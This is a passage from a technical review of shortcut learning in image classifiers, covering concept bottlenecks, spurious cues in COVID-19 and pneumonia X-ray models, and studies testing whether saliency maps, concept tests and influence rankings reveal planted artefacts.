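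Developers can reduce leakage by training f on true concepts, because f then cannot learn to use the extra information. The bird experiment suggests that this is not enough, since the version trained this way made as many errors on shuffled backgrounds as the jointly trained one. Those errors probably came from wrong concept scores.

KnoBo has two other defences. Its concept classifiers learn from separate images, so training doesn't reward them for encoding the diagnosis in the confounded dataset. The sign penalty also discourages the trick with two similar questions, since both weights should be positive. But the penalty is an average over 300 weights, one for each pairing of two diagnoses with 150 findings, so a single weight with the wrong sign adds less than 0.007 to it. The model can still learn the trick if the shortcut improves its predictions enough.

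### Findings that are shortcuts themselves

A concept classifier can also learn a shortcut. Patients who are too ill to stand have their chests X-rayed lying down, and their reports may mention fluid around the lungs more often. A classifier for fluid could then learn to detect the patient's position instead of the fluid. The final layer would give "fluid" a positive weight, as a doctor would expect, so nothing in the readable part of the model would look wrong.

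Some of KnoBo's candidate questions had more obvious problems. Two medical students reviewed 300 of them from several versions of the system and rejected some as irrelevant, including whether a lesion was on the limbs and whether it involved the face and scalp. Those are the two groups in the body site test. The students also objected to questions that can't be answered from a single image, such as whether a lesion had changed in size. A classifier will still give a score for such a question, but the score must reflect something else in the picture.

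This is modest evidence that people can recognise bad concepts from their names. However, Yang and colleagues do not report how KnoBo performs without the questions the students rejected.

Overwriting wrong concept scores can improve predictions, but someone has to do it for each patient. In the knee study, supplying the true values of just two concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, instead let a person delete a concept from the whole model. They point out that deletion can fail if the remaining concepts carry the same information, or if the model relied so heavily on the deleted concept that it can no longer predict well.

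Their method, CBDebug, therefore retrains the model after the deletion. It uses the deleted concept's scores to find training images that go against the misleading pattern, and gives those images more weight. To calculate the weights, it shuffles the labels in a copy of the data, which breaks any link between the concept and the label. A classifier then estimates the probability η that an image with a given concept score and label came from the shuffled copy. The image's weight is

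u = η / (1 − η).

Suppose half the training pictures show waterbirds and half show landbirds, with 95% of each on the matching background. Waterbirds on water make up 47.5% of the real data and 25% of the shuffled data, so each of these pictures gets a weight of 25 / 47.5, or about 0.53. Waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the real data and 25% of the shuffled data, so each gets a weight of 10. A picture with a mismatched background therefore counts 19 times as much as one with a matching background. CBDebug also pastes different backgrounds into some of the matching pictures.

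Enouen and Galhotra report that reweighting improved accuracy on the worst-performing group by up to 26% compared with the original model on benchmark datasets. This supports using concepts to correct models, because people identified a concept, the researchers acted on it and the model did better where the shortcut failed. However, the shortcuts in these datasets were already known, which makes the bad concepts easier to recognise. Reweighting also needs training examples that break the spurious pattern, and KnoBo's ten datasets had none, so it would not have helped there.

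Some newer bottlenecks start from an existing opaque model and learn to match its predictions. *AnyBottle* (2026), which builds compact bottlenecks this way, warns that if the original model relies on a shortcut, a faithful bottleneck may reproduce it instead of exposing it. A short list of sensible concepts therefore does not prove that the original model is sound.

### Bottlenecks on changed images

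Bottlenecks can also fail without a planted shortcut. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, added bottlenecks to large pretrained vision models and tested them on altered images. The bottlenecks were not reliably more robust than opaque classifiers using the same features. When the image content changed, for example from a water background to a land one, their accuracy fell even further.

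Choi and colleagues describe three causes. Noise or blur can change a concept's score even though the concept is still there. A change of background can alter which concepts are present, so the old weights no longer suit the new images. The list of concepts may also lack one needed for the new images, in which case no set of weights will work.

Their remedy adapts the bottleneck to unlabelled images from the new setting. It adjusts how the model detects each concept so that the concept scores resemble those from training, then updates the final weights and adds some new concepts. This raised accuracy by up to 28% and made the bottlenecks roughly as accurate as opaque classifiers. A bottleneck can therefore recover from a shift, but this result doesn't show that it transfers better than an opaque model. The new concepts come from the data, not from an expert, so someone would have to check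 what they mean.

These results conflict with KnoBo's less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues also tested LaBo, a bottleneck that chose its concepts using each confounded dataset and scored them by their general similarity to the image. It reached only 34.8% on the reversed X-rays and 51.4% on the reversed skin images, close to the results for an unchanged network with no concepts. Named concepts seem to offer little protection unless the classifiers that detect them are good and the final weights make medical sense.

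### A breast cancer model at two other sites

Yang and colleagues created their shifts by choosing which images went into each dataset. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) tested a finished model on patients from elsewhere. Rudin, who argued for transparent models, is a co-author.

The model, IAIA-BL, receives the part of a mammogram that contains a lump. It compares the edge of the lump with examples from its training data and scores it as smooth, blurred or spiky. A logistic regression then predicts cancer from those scores, with spiky edges raising the risk most. The researchers had trained the model on 516 images from Duke University. They tested it on 103 images from Emory University and 425 from iCAD, a company that sells software for detecting cancer. They compared it with VGG-16, an opaque network trained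 on the same Duke images. The table gives the AUROC for classifying the edge.

| Model | Duke | Emory | iCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| VGG-16 (opaque) | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The readable model's performance fell slightly more than the opaque one's at both sites, although the differences are well within the margin of error. Across all the models tested, the AUROC for predicting cancer fell by an average of 0.12. These results, which come from real outside data, do not support the idea that naming a finding first makes a model transfer better.

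IAIA-BL's strongest activity stayed mostly inside the box that marked the lump, with 94% falling inside it at Duke, 100% at Emory and 92% at iCAD. A training penalty for using tissue outside the lesion probably helped. For VGG-16, a common saliency method gave 64%, 72% and 16%. Moffett and colleagues conclude that interpretability can generalise even when performance does not. A heatmap centred on the lump could still falsely reassure a hospital, because the model may be misclassifying a smooth edge as spiky. A radiologist could catch that mistake by checking the edge score against the image, though the study did not test whether radiologists would.

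Differences in labelling may explain part of the drop. One radiologist labelled the edges in the Duke training images, while the other sites supplied their own labels, and iCAD recorded only whether an edge was spiky. If radiologists at different sites disagree about what counts as a blurred edge, a model can lose accuracy by reproducing the judgement of the radiologist whose labels it learned from. Concept bottlenecks are particularly vulnerable to this because their concepts are human categories.

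*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested several network designs across public collections. All of them did well when trained and tested on the same dataset, and poorly when tested on a different one. For chest X-rays too, the size of the loss depended more on which datasets were used for training and testing than on the design.

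## COVID-19 X-ray classifiers exposed by their explanations

Post hoc explanations can also expose shortcuts in networks that have no bottleneck. The best evidence comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many teams reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt typical versions of these networks and found that they relied heavily on shortcuts.

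### Positive and negative images from different sources

X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce in early 2020, so developers often took positive images from one source and negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the two sources then predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues copied this arrangement in their first dataset, which had 312 positive images from an online collection of figures from papers and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Their second dataset was meant to be fairer, with 96,270 negative images from a hospital in Valencia, Spain, and 1,596 positive ones from hospitals in the same region.

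They trained a standard network on each dataset and tested it on both. DeGrave and colleagues report these AUROCs:

| Training data | Internal test | External test (the other dataset) |
|---|---|---|
| American hospital and online collection | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first network lost almost half of its advantage over guessing, and the second lost about 60%. The Spanish result surprised the researchers, who had expected images from a single region to contain fewer shortcuts.

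The researchers also considered whether the drop could simply reflect differences between the patients. Patients whose X-rays appear in journals probably have obvious signs of COVID-19, while many Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but perhaps normal lungs. However, when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, the score of the network trained on the Spanish data still fell from 0.97 to 0.74.

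Simpler models, including a logistic regression on 1,024 features that a network had learned from ordinary photographs, did not shrink the gap. In the intensive-care study, simpler models had transferred better, but researchers had chosen their inputs by hand. Limiting how a model combines its inputs does little if the inputs themselves contain the shortcut.

### What the maps and altered images showed

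The external test revealed that something was wrong but not what it was. To find out, DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps with a method called Expected Gradients. It gives pixel i of an image x the score

φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (slope of the output with respect to pixel i),

where x′ is a randomly chosen negative training image and the slope is taken at a random point on the way from x′ to x. If the model were a simple weighted sum of pixels, the score would be the pixel's weight times its difference from the average negative image.

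Some maps highlighted the lungs, as they should. Many also highlighted the markers that technicians use to show left and right, which had a different style in each source, or arrows that appeared only in the online collection. In one positive image the brightest areas were the bottom corners, and in another the only highlighted region was the diaphragm. Radiologists do not normally check these areas for COVID-19, but their appearance varies with how the patient stands and the direction of the X-ray beam through the body.

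The second method produced counterfactual images, which show how an X-ray would have to change to resemble one from the opposite class. One network learned to turn negative images into positive-looking ones, and another learned the reverse. Two more networks tried to tell the results from real X-rays, which pushed the changes towards realism. A further penalty,

‖F(G(x)) − x‖,

kept each patient recognisable: converting an image with G and back again with F had to return something close to the original.

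The converted images had cloudier or clearer lungs, which are real signs of the disease or its absence. They also gained or lost markers and had different brightness at the borders. The networks that converted the images learned what separates the two groups, but that may not be what a classifier uses. So the researchers gave the converted images to their classifiers, which reliably predicted the new class. This confirms that the conversion changed features the classifiers depend on, but it doesn't show which changes mattered.

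### Swapping the markers

The most convincing step was to edit the X-rays directly. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive images. The classifier outputs log-odds, and the table also shows these as probabilities of COVID-19.

| Edit | Before | After |
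|---|---|---|
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | −13.86 (one in a million) | −0.01 (50%) |
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | 10.00 (99.995%) | 4.37 (98.8%) |
| Shoulders of a negative image moved to the top corners | −11.24 (0.001%) | −4.77 (0.8%) |

Any edit to an image might change a network's output, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score as much.

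This rules out the possibility that the maps merely looked suspicious. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), a study of X-ray networks' internal parts, objects that heatmaps cannot establish causation. A heatmap alone cannot, but an edit with a control can show that a marker affects the output. The paper also points out that DeGrave and colleagues did not identify which components inside the network carry the shortcut.

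The 1,000 random patches show that the marker matters in these particular images, but not how often it matters across the dataset. The positive image stayed firmly positive without its original marker, so the classifier must have used other features, which could be signs of real disease or more shortcuts.

The researchers suspected a shortcut from the way developers had assembled the data, and they had an external test to confirm that something was wrong, so this was not a blind test of inspection. In an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek warned that a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that "problems only become clear once you look at many images". Someone without the researchers' suspicions might have stopped after a few reassuring maps. Tests with planted artefacts address that possibility directly.

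### A photographer's tag and a metal token

The COVID-19 study is one of several in which explanations exposed a cue that could not be seen from accuracy alone. The best-known case is a horse classifier examined by Lapuschkin and colleagues. They used a public collection of 9,963 photographs, in which about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in a corner. The classifier recognised horses about as well as a neural network did, but its heatmaps centred on the tag, while the network's centred on the horse and rider.

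Lapuschkin and colleagues made the heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output back through its layers and divides it among the pixels, so that the pixel scores add up to the output. They then edited the images, as in the COVID-19 study. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and adding one to a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the competition that used these photographs had overlooked the tags for years, although explaining a single image could be enough to reveal them.

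Some shortcuts are harder to see, and even experts who know what they are looking for can miss them. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heatmaps for all 20 object categories and missed that their own neural network used the padding at the edges of aeroplane pictures. Software had added the padding to make the pictures square, and in aeroplane pictures it was mostly plain blue. They found the problem only after they grouped the heatmaps automatically by similarity and saw an unexpected cluster.

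Hospitals leave similar traces in their X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on images from both had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined, and 0.815 on images from the third system, in Indiana.

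The 0.931 also overstates how well the network performed at the first two hospitals. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The combined score was higher because the network could rank nearly everyone from Mount Sinai above nearly everyone from the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital, without using the images, scored 0.861.

Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation without heatmaps, by changing the training data. They gave both hospitals the same pneumonia rate in one training set, and the network scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. In another set they raised the rate to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and cut it to 0.1% at the NIH. The internal score rose to 0.899, while the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are imprecise, but the results are still strong evidence that the link between hospital and disease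 caused the problem.

Heatmaps did help show how a network could identify the hospital. A separate network trained for that task was right for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images, and its maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient. But the token was not essential. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Covering the token would have made the maps look better without removing the shortcut.

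This study is also the source of Rudin's example of the word "portable", a problem she thought would never have gone unnoticed with an explainable model. Mount Sinai's emergency department stored its portable X-rays with inverted colours and distinctive text, and a network could separate them perfectly from those taken on the wards. Zech and colleagues say they noticed these features only after reviewing the images by hand.

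### Shortcuts that both hospitals share

An external test exposes a shortcut only if the spurious correlation does not hold at the second site. Suppose half the patients at a hospital have a disease, and staff use a portable machine for 90% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones. Images from this machine carry a printed label. One classifier uses the lungs and is right for 90% of patients at any hospital, while another uses only the label.

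| Test site | Classifier that uses the lungs | Classifier that uses the label |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 90% | 90% |
| Second hospital with the same practice | 90% | 90% |
| Clinic that scans everyone on a fixed machine | 90% | 50% |

The internal and external tests cannot distinguish the two classifiers. At the clinic, the second one classifies every patient as healthy, including those with COVID-19. A saliency map made at the first hospital could reveal the difference, because it would highlight the label. Someone could then paste the label onto a healthy patient's fixed-machine X-ray and watch the prediction change. If the hospital recorded which machine it used for each X-ray, comparing patients scanned on the same machine would also reveal the problem, but someone would first have to suspect the machine.

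DeGrave and colleagues found shortcuts shared by both of their datasets. Networks trained on one dataset to recognise a patient's sex, or the direction of the X-ray beam, still had AUROCs of at least 0.949 on the other. Differences in patient position also ran in the same direction in both datasets. Some of the external score of 0.76 may come from such shortcuts, and the researchers conclude that only a minority of their models' performance reflects real signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, but they showed only that the models could use shared shortcuts and did not measure how much of the 0.76 came from them.

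Medical practice often produces such shortcuts. Zech and colleagues mention pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that doctors often treat with a chest tube. A network that detects the tube may do well at any hospital but miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. The asthma example had the same problem. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that a general model asked to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays relied on a concept named "wiring", which covered pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. In most hospitals, sick patients have more of these.

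Inspecting a map can also fail to expose a shortcut such as a chest tube. The tube lies inside the chest, so a map that highlights it may look medically reasonable to someone who checks only the location of the bright area. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites evidence that networks also exploit features of medical images that people cannot see, and argues that methods for finding shortcuts have to cover these features too.

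### Models trained without labels

Developers now often start from a large pretrained model and add a small classifier for their own task. If the pretrained model relies on an irrelevant cue, every classifier built on it may rely on that cue too. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) looked for such cues in models trained without diagnosis or category labels. The journal version is *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

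One of the models was PubMedCLIP, which learned to match medical images to their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a COVID-19 classifier on its features, using images from the same American hospital and online collection as DeGrave and colleagues. The classifier's accuracy was 88.6%, weighting positive and negative images equally. On images from the online collection alone, accuracy was 75.2%, and the classifier wrongly flagged 40% of the negative images. That is only about ten mistakes out of 25 images, but it got every negative image from the hospital right, a clear sign that the image's source was helping it classify.

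To explain the pretrained model without any diagnostic task, they examined which pairs of images it treats as similar. The model turns each image into a list of numbers Φ, and the similarity of two images is

Σ Φₖ(x) × Φₖ(x′).

The researchers' method, BiLRP, divides the total similarity between two images among pairs of patches, one from each image. For two COVID-19 X-rays, much of the similarity came from text printed on both. The researchers did not need to know where either image came from, so this check can work when a dataset's records are poor.

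They tested the same idea more directly on CLIP, a general model trained on images and captions from the internet. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. When the researchers added a logo to every test picture, CLIP's accuracy at identifying types of truck fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, and removing the features that responded most to text restored it. Two models trained on images alone lost almost no accuracy, which suggests that CLIP's reliance on logos came from learning to match pictures to captions.

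Kauffmann and colleagues also tested a program that detects faulty products by comparing them with pictures of sound ones. Its heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects, but also some of the background. By also dividing the score between coarse and fine detail, they traced the background activity to very fine detail unrelated to defects. They reasoned that the program might fail if that detail disappeared. When they switched to a smoother method of shrinking the pictures, the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the pictures were better. The explanation helped to predict a failure, as Lee and colleagues ask of interpretability research. An ordinary heatmap would probably not have been enough, because most of it looked right.

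### Finding shortcuts without explanations

Other methods look for shortcuts without explaining predictions. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, built networks that each detect one specific artefact. They randomly split 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two halves and changed the contrast or sharpness of one half. A network trained to separate the halves could only use that change, because none of the X-rays showed disease.

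Each detector then had to pass two checks. It had to score close to 0.5 on a COVID-19 dataset whose positive and negative images came from the same hospitals in the same months, to show that it was not responding to the disease. It also had to score close to 1 when the researchers added the artefact to one class. Detectors that passed could be run on any other dataset before anyone trained a diagnostic model on it.

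They flagged COVIDx, a public collection from one of the projects whose data DeGrave and colleagues had imitated. The sharpness detector separated its positive and negative images with an AUROC of 0.84, and the contrast detector with 0.81. On three collections curated by medical professionals, the scores were between 0.45 and 0.56. Zhang and colleagues then compared diagnostic models trained on COVIDx and on the dataset from the first check:

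| Training data | Internal test | Three external tests |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Same hospitals, same months | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

Anyone choosing by the internal test would have picked the wrong model. The detectors gave a useful warning, but they do not prove that contrast and sharpness caused the failure, since COVIDx probably contained other shortcuts. They also find only what someone has thought to look for, so a contrast detector would miss a chest tube.

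Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, avoid having to name the artefact. They shuffle the pixels of every image at random and train a second model on the results. Shuffling destroys the anatomy but keeps the number of dark and bright pixels, so if the second model still beats guessing, they treat its advantage as a shortcut. They then estimate performance elsewhere as

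estimated external AUROC = internal AUROC − shuffled AUROC + 0.5.

They tried this on 13 datasets, which also included heart traces, lung sounds and doctors' notes. The table gives four of the comparisons. Some estimates differ from the formula's results by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Data | Internal | Shuffled | Estimated external | Actual external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
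| General chest X-rays | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Lung CT scans | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

On average, the internal AUROC was 0.20 too high and the estimate 0.04 too low. That is impressive for a method that uses no outside data, and developers would have had an early warning from the COVID-19 result. The estimates were less reliable for individual datasets. The one for heart traces was far too low, and in three of the 11 comparisons the internal AUROC was at least as close to the true value.

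The method assumes that disease appears in the arrangement of pixels and not in their overall brightness. Ong Ly and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect a shortcut that leaves the pixel counts unchanged. Shoulder position in the COVID-19 images could be such a shortcut, if moving the shoulders barely changes the overall mix of dark and bright pixels. Shared shortcuts cause the opposite error, because the formula subtracts their contribution even though they would still work at the next hospital.

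| Method | What it finds | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| External test | A loss of accuracy at another site | Labelled data from that site |
| Saliency maps with edited images | A visible cue that changes the output | A trained model, and someone who can tell that the cue is irrelevant |
| Automatic grouping of heatmaps | Unusual groups of predictions across a whole dataset | A trained model, many heatmaps and someone to judge the groups |
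| Detectors for a named artefact | A difference in that artefact between the classes of a dataset | The artefact's name, a way to imitate it and a clean dataset for checking |
| Training on shuffled data | A rough estimate of external AUROC | No named artefact, but the assumption that useful signals depend on arrangement |

Only the explanation-based methods can identify a specific cue that nobody had specified in advance. A hospital using the shuffling method might learn to expect an AUROC of 0.68 instead of 0.99, but it would not learn that it should check the markers.

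## Planted artefacts that explanations missed

The researchers who exposed shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers already suspected their data. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations help someone who has no such suspicion. Their example is an engineer who receives a finished network for grading knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. They planted the artefacts themselves, so they knew what a good explanation of each network should show.

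### A tag, a stripe and a blur

The experiments covered three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task, the researchers altered the training images of a single class by adding a small "MGH" tag, adding a pair of vertical stripes, or blurring the background. For the hand X-rays, that class was children who had not reached puberty.

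A network trained on altered images might still ignore the artefact, so Adebayo and colleagues checked each one with a spurious score. They took images that lacked the artefact and that the network had assigned to some other class, added the artefact, and calculated

spurious score = images that switch to the altered class / images tested.

If the tag moves 900 of 1,000 hand X-rays into the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a network as affected if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three artefacts. The study therefore leaves out networks that rely only partly on an artefact, which are probably common in practice.

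They then compared pairs of explanations in three ways.

| Measure | What it compares | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | The affected network's explanation of an image with the artefact, and an ideal explanation that marks only the artefact | The explanation reveals an artefact that the user already has in mind |
| Cause for concern | The affected and normal networks' explanations of an image without the artefact | Someone who sees only clean images would notice nothing wrong |
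| False alarm | The affected and normal networks' explanations of an image with the artefact | The explanation looks much the same whether or not the network uses the artefact |

They compared saliency maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. As a rule of thumb, they treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak resemblance, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

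### Saliency maps marked the tag whether or not it mattered

All four saliency methods in the study start from the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. One uses the gradient as it is. SmoothGrad averages it over 50 noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients adds it up along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network. The table gives the results for hand X-rays. Its last column compares the normal network's map of a tagged image with the ideal map, which marks only the tag.

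| Method | Known tag | Known blur | Cause for concern (tag) | False alarm (tag) | Normal network against ideal map (tag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The maps marked a known tag fairly well but largely missed the blur. The blur result is in some doubt because another table in the paper's appendix gives scores from 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison.

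The last column is the most worrying. With plain gradients, the map's similarity to the ideal one was 0.65 when the network relied on the tag and 0.56 when it ignored the tag. For the dog photographs, the normal network's map was the closer match (0.76 against 0.71). A user who saw a bright tag on such a map would learn very little about whether the network used it. Guided backpropagation was best at finding a known tag but also gave the most false alarms. Earlier work had found that maps from methods of this kind hardly depend on the network's later layers.

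Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested false alarms more directly with pictures of cats and dogs. They trained one group of networks with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, a second group with the watermark on half of each, and a third with no watermarks. The first group learned a shortcut, and its AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark no longer predicted the animal. Yet on watermarked pictures, all five saliency methods gave the marked area roughly twice the average importance, whichever group the network came from. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, while whether the watermark had been informative or random during training explained only 2% to 3%. The marked area's importance was highest for the networks trained without watermarks.

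One of the five methods, with the same settings, had revealed the photographer's tag in the horse pictures. Clark and colleagues say that researchers should re-examine such successes, because the maps may have highlighted the tag simply for standing out. The horse result still holds because Lapuschkin and colleagues also confirmed it by editing the pictures, but a bright tag on a map is only a reason to run such a test. Clark and colleagues also ignored the sign of each pixel's score, which shows whether the pixel pushed the prediction towards a class or away from it, so they may have discarded some useful information.

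A second experiment darkened half the animal pictures and lightened half the vehicle pictures. The AUROC of networks trained on these pictures fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class. For most explanation methods, the importance given to lightness depended on how bright the test picture was and barely on what the network had learned. As with the blur, the shortcut was spread over the whole image, so a map had few specific regions to highlight.

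*Hide and Seek* (2026) reports a better result for a newer method that scores concepts instead of pixels. The researchers added a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of the training images, in steps of ten percentage points, and trained a classifier at each rate. The method's scores tracked the classifiers' reliance on the block, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. But seeing this trend required 11 classifiers with known amounts of contamination, and the engineer has only one classifier.

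### Concept tests and influential training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested a method called TCAV, which measures how much a network depends on a concept that the user chooses. The user collects images that show the concept, such as hospital tags, and others that do not. A linear classifier then learns to separate the network's internal activity for the two sets, which gives a direction v for the concept. The sensitivity of a class to the concept is

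(gradient of the class score with respect to the internal activity) · v.

It is positive if adding more of the concept would raise the score for that class.

For the hand X-rays, the concepts were regions that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist, and the artefacts themselves. TCAV showed that the affected networks relied on the tag and the stripes. It did not wrongly flag normal networks, which makes it more trustworthy than the saliency maps when someone has a particular artefact in mind. But it detected the blur poorly, even when the researchers tested for it directly. And if nobody thought to test for the tag, the scores for the medical concepts gave no detectable sign of a problem.

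One existing method lets software propose the concepts by cutting images into segments and grouping similar ones. When the researchers tried the segmentation step, it isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

The third type of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. It estimates how the error on one test image would change if a given training image counted for more:

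influence = −(gradient of the test error) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the training image's error),

where H describes how the total training error curves as the network's weights change. When the test image had a tag, more of the top-ranked training images for an affected network had tags too. The user would still have to choose a tagged test image and notice what the training images shared.

A common quality check for these rankings could mislead the user by making a network with a shortcut look better than one without. The check counts how many of the top training images belong to the same class as the test image. The affected networks did better on it, probably because all the tagged training images came from one class.

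### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people could use the explanations by asking 200 participants to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model before, and about a quarter were unfamiliar with machine learning. Each participant rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only a randomly chosen group that the classifiers might rely on spurious signals. The control condition showed only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

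| Explanation | No hint, normal | No hint, faulty | Hint, normal | Hint, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a hint, no explanation led people to reject the faulty classifier. With a hint, only the concept test did.

Judging by the median ratings, explanations did slightly better than that conclusion suggests. With saliency maps or concept tests, people rated the faulty classifier one point below the normal one, both with and without the hint. People who saw only predictions did not rate it lower. The explanations seem to have made participants unsure, which could be useful if it led them to ask for further tests. Unfortunately, the hint lowered the rating of the normal classifier among people who saw concept tests or no explanation.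 Medians on a five-point scale are also crude, and an engineer needs more than a rating of 3 to decide whether to approve a network.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), had found a similar gap between what saliency maps showed and what people decided. It trained a classifier on images in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The maps marked the backgrounds well, yet people did not reject this classifier as firmly as they rejected classifiers with other faults, perhaps because they thought sky was a reasonable clue to a bird.

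### Differences that a trained classifier can see

The cause-for-concern scores seem to conflict with the claim that explanations are ineffective when the artefact is unknown. On clean hand X-rays, three of the four saliency methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which means the affected and normal networks' maps resembled each other only weakly even when there was no tag to mark. But the engineer has only the affected network, so she can't tell that its maps are unusual. The measure also doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the tag, since two normal networks with different random starting weights might have different maps too.

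Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dealt with both problems by training many networks. They used images of simple computer-generated shapes and planted one of three artefacts: a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image. For each artefact they trained 100 affected and 100 normal networks. They then trained a second classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network had produced it. They trained it on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30, so it could not succeed by memorising the quirks of individual networks.

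In theory, the lowest average error this classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

1 − D,

where D is 0 if affected and normal networks produce explanations from the same distribution and 1 if their explanations never overlap. The researchers report the classifier's accuracy instead, because the error was difficult to estimate. An accuracy of 0.5 is guessing.

| Artefact | Flat shapes: saliency maps | Flat shapes: influential images | Flat shapes: concepts | 3D shapes: saliency maps | 3D shapes: influential images | 3D shapes: concepts |
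|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The saliency maps came from integrated gradients, one of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues had tested. A person looking at them would see no obvious sign of trouble. For the 3D shapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even on artefact-free images from classes that the researchers had not altered.

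This shows that the explanations contain evidence of a shortcut, but not that the engineer could use that evidence. The classifier had learned from 70 networks labelled as relying on the same artefact it was looking for. Anyone able to produce those networks would already know which artefact to check for. A fairer test of unknown artefacts would train the classifier on some kinds of artefact and test it on others.

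Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the earlier measures. Saliency maps they made from pure noise scored 0.965 for known-signal detection, against 1.000 for perfect maps. Their own classifier had an accuracy of only 0.51 on the noise maps, correctly indicating that they were useless. The simple pictures may partly explain the high similarity score, since Adebayo and colleagues had measured almost no similarity between random images of their own. Even so, a similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what a useless map would score on the same pictures.

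### A network built to show its reasoning

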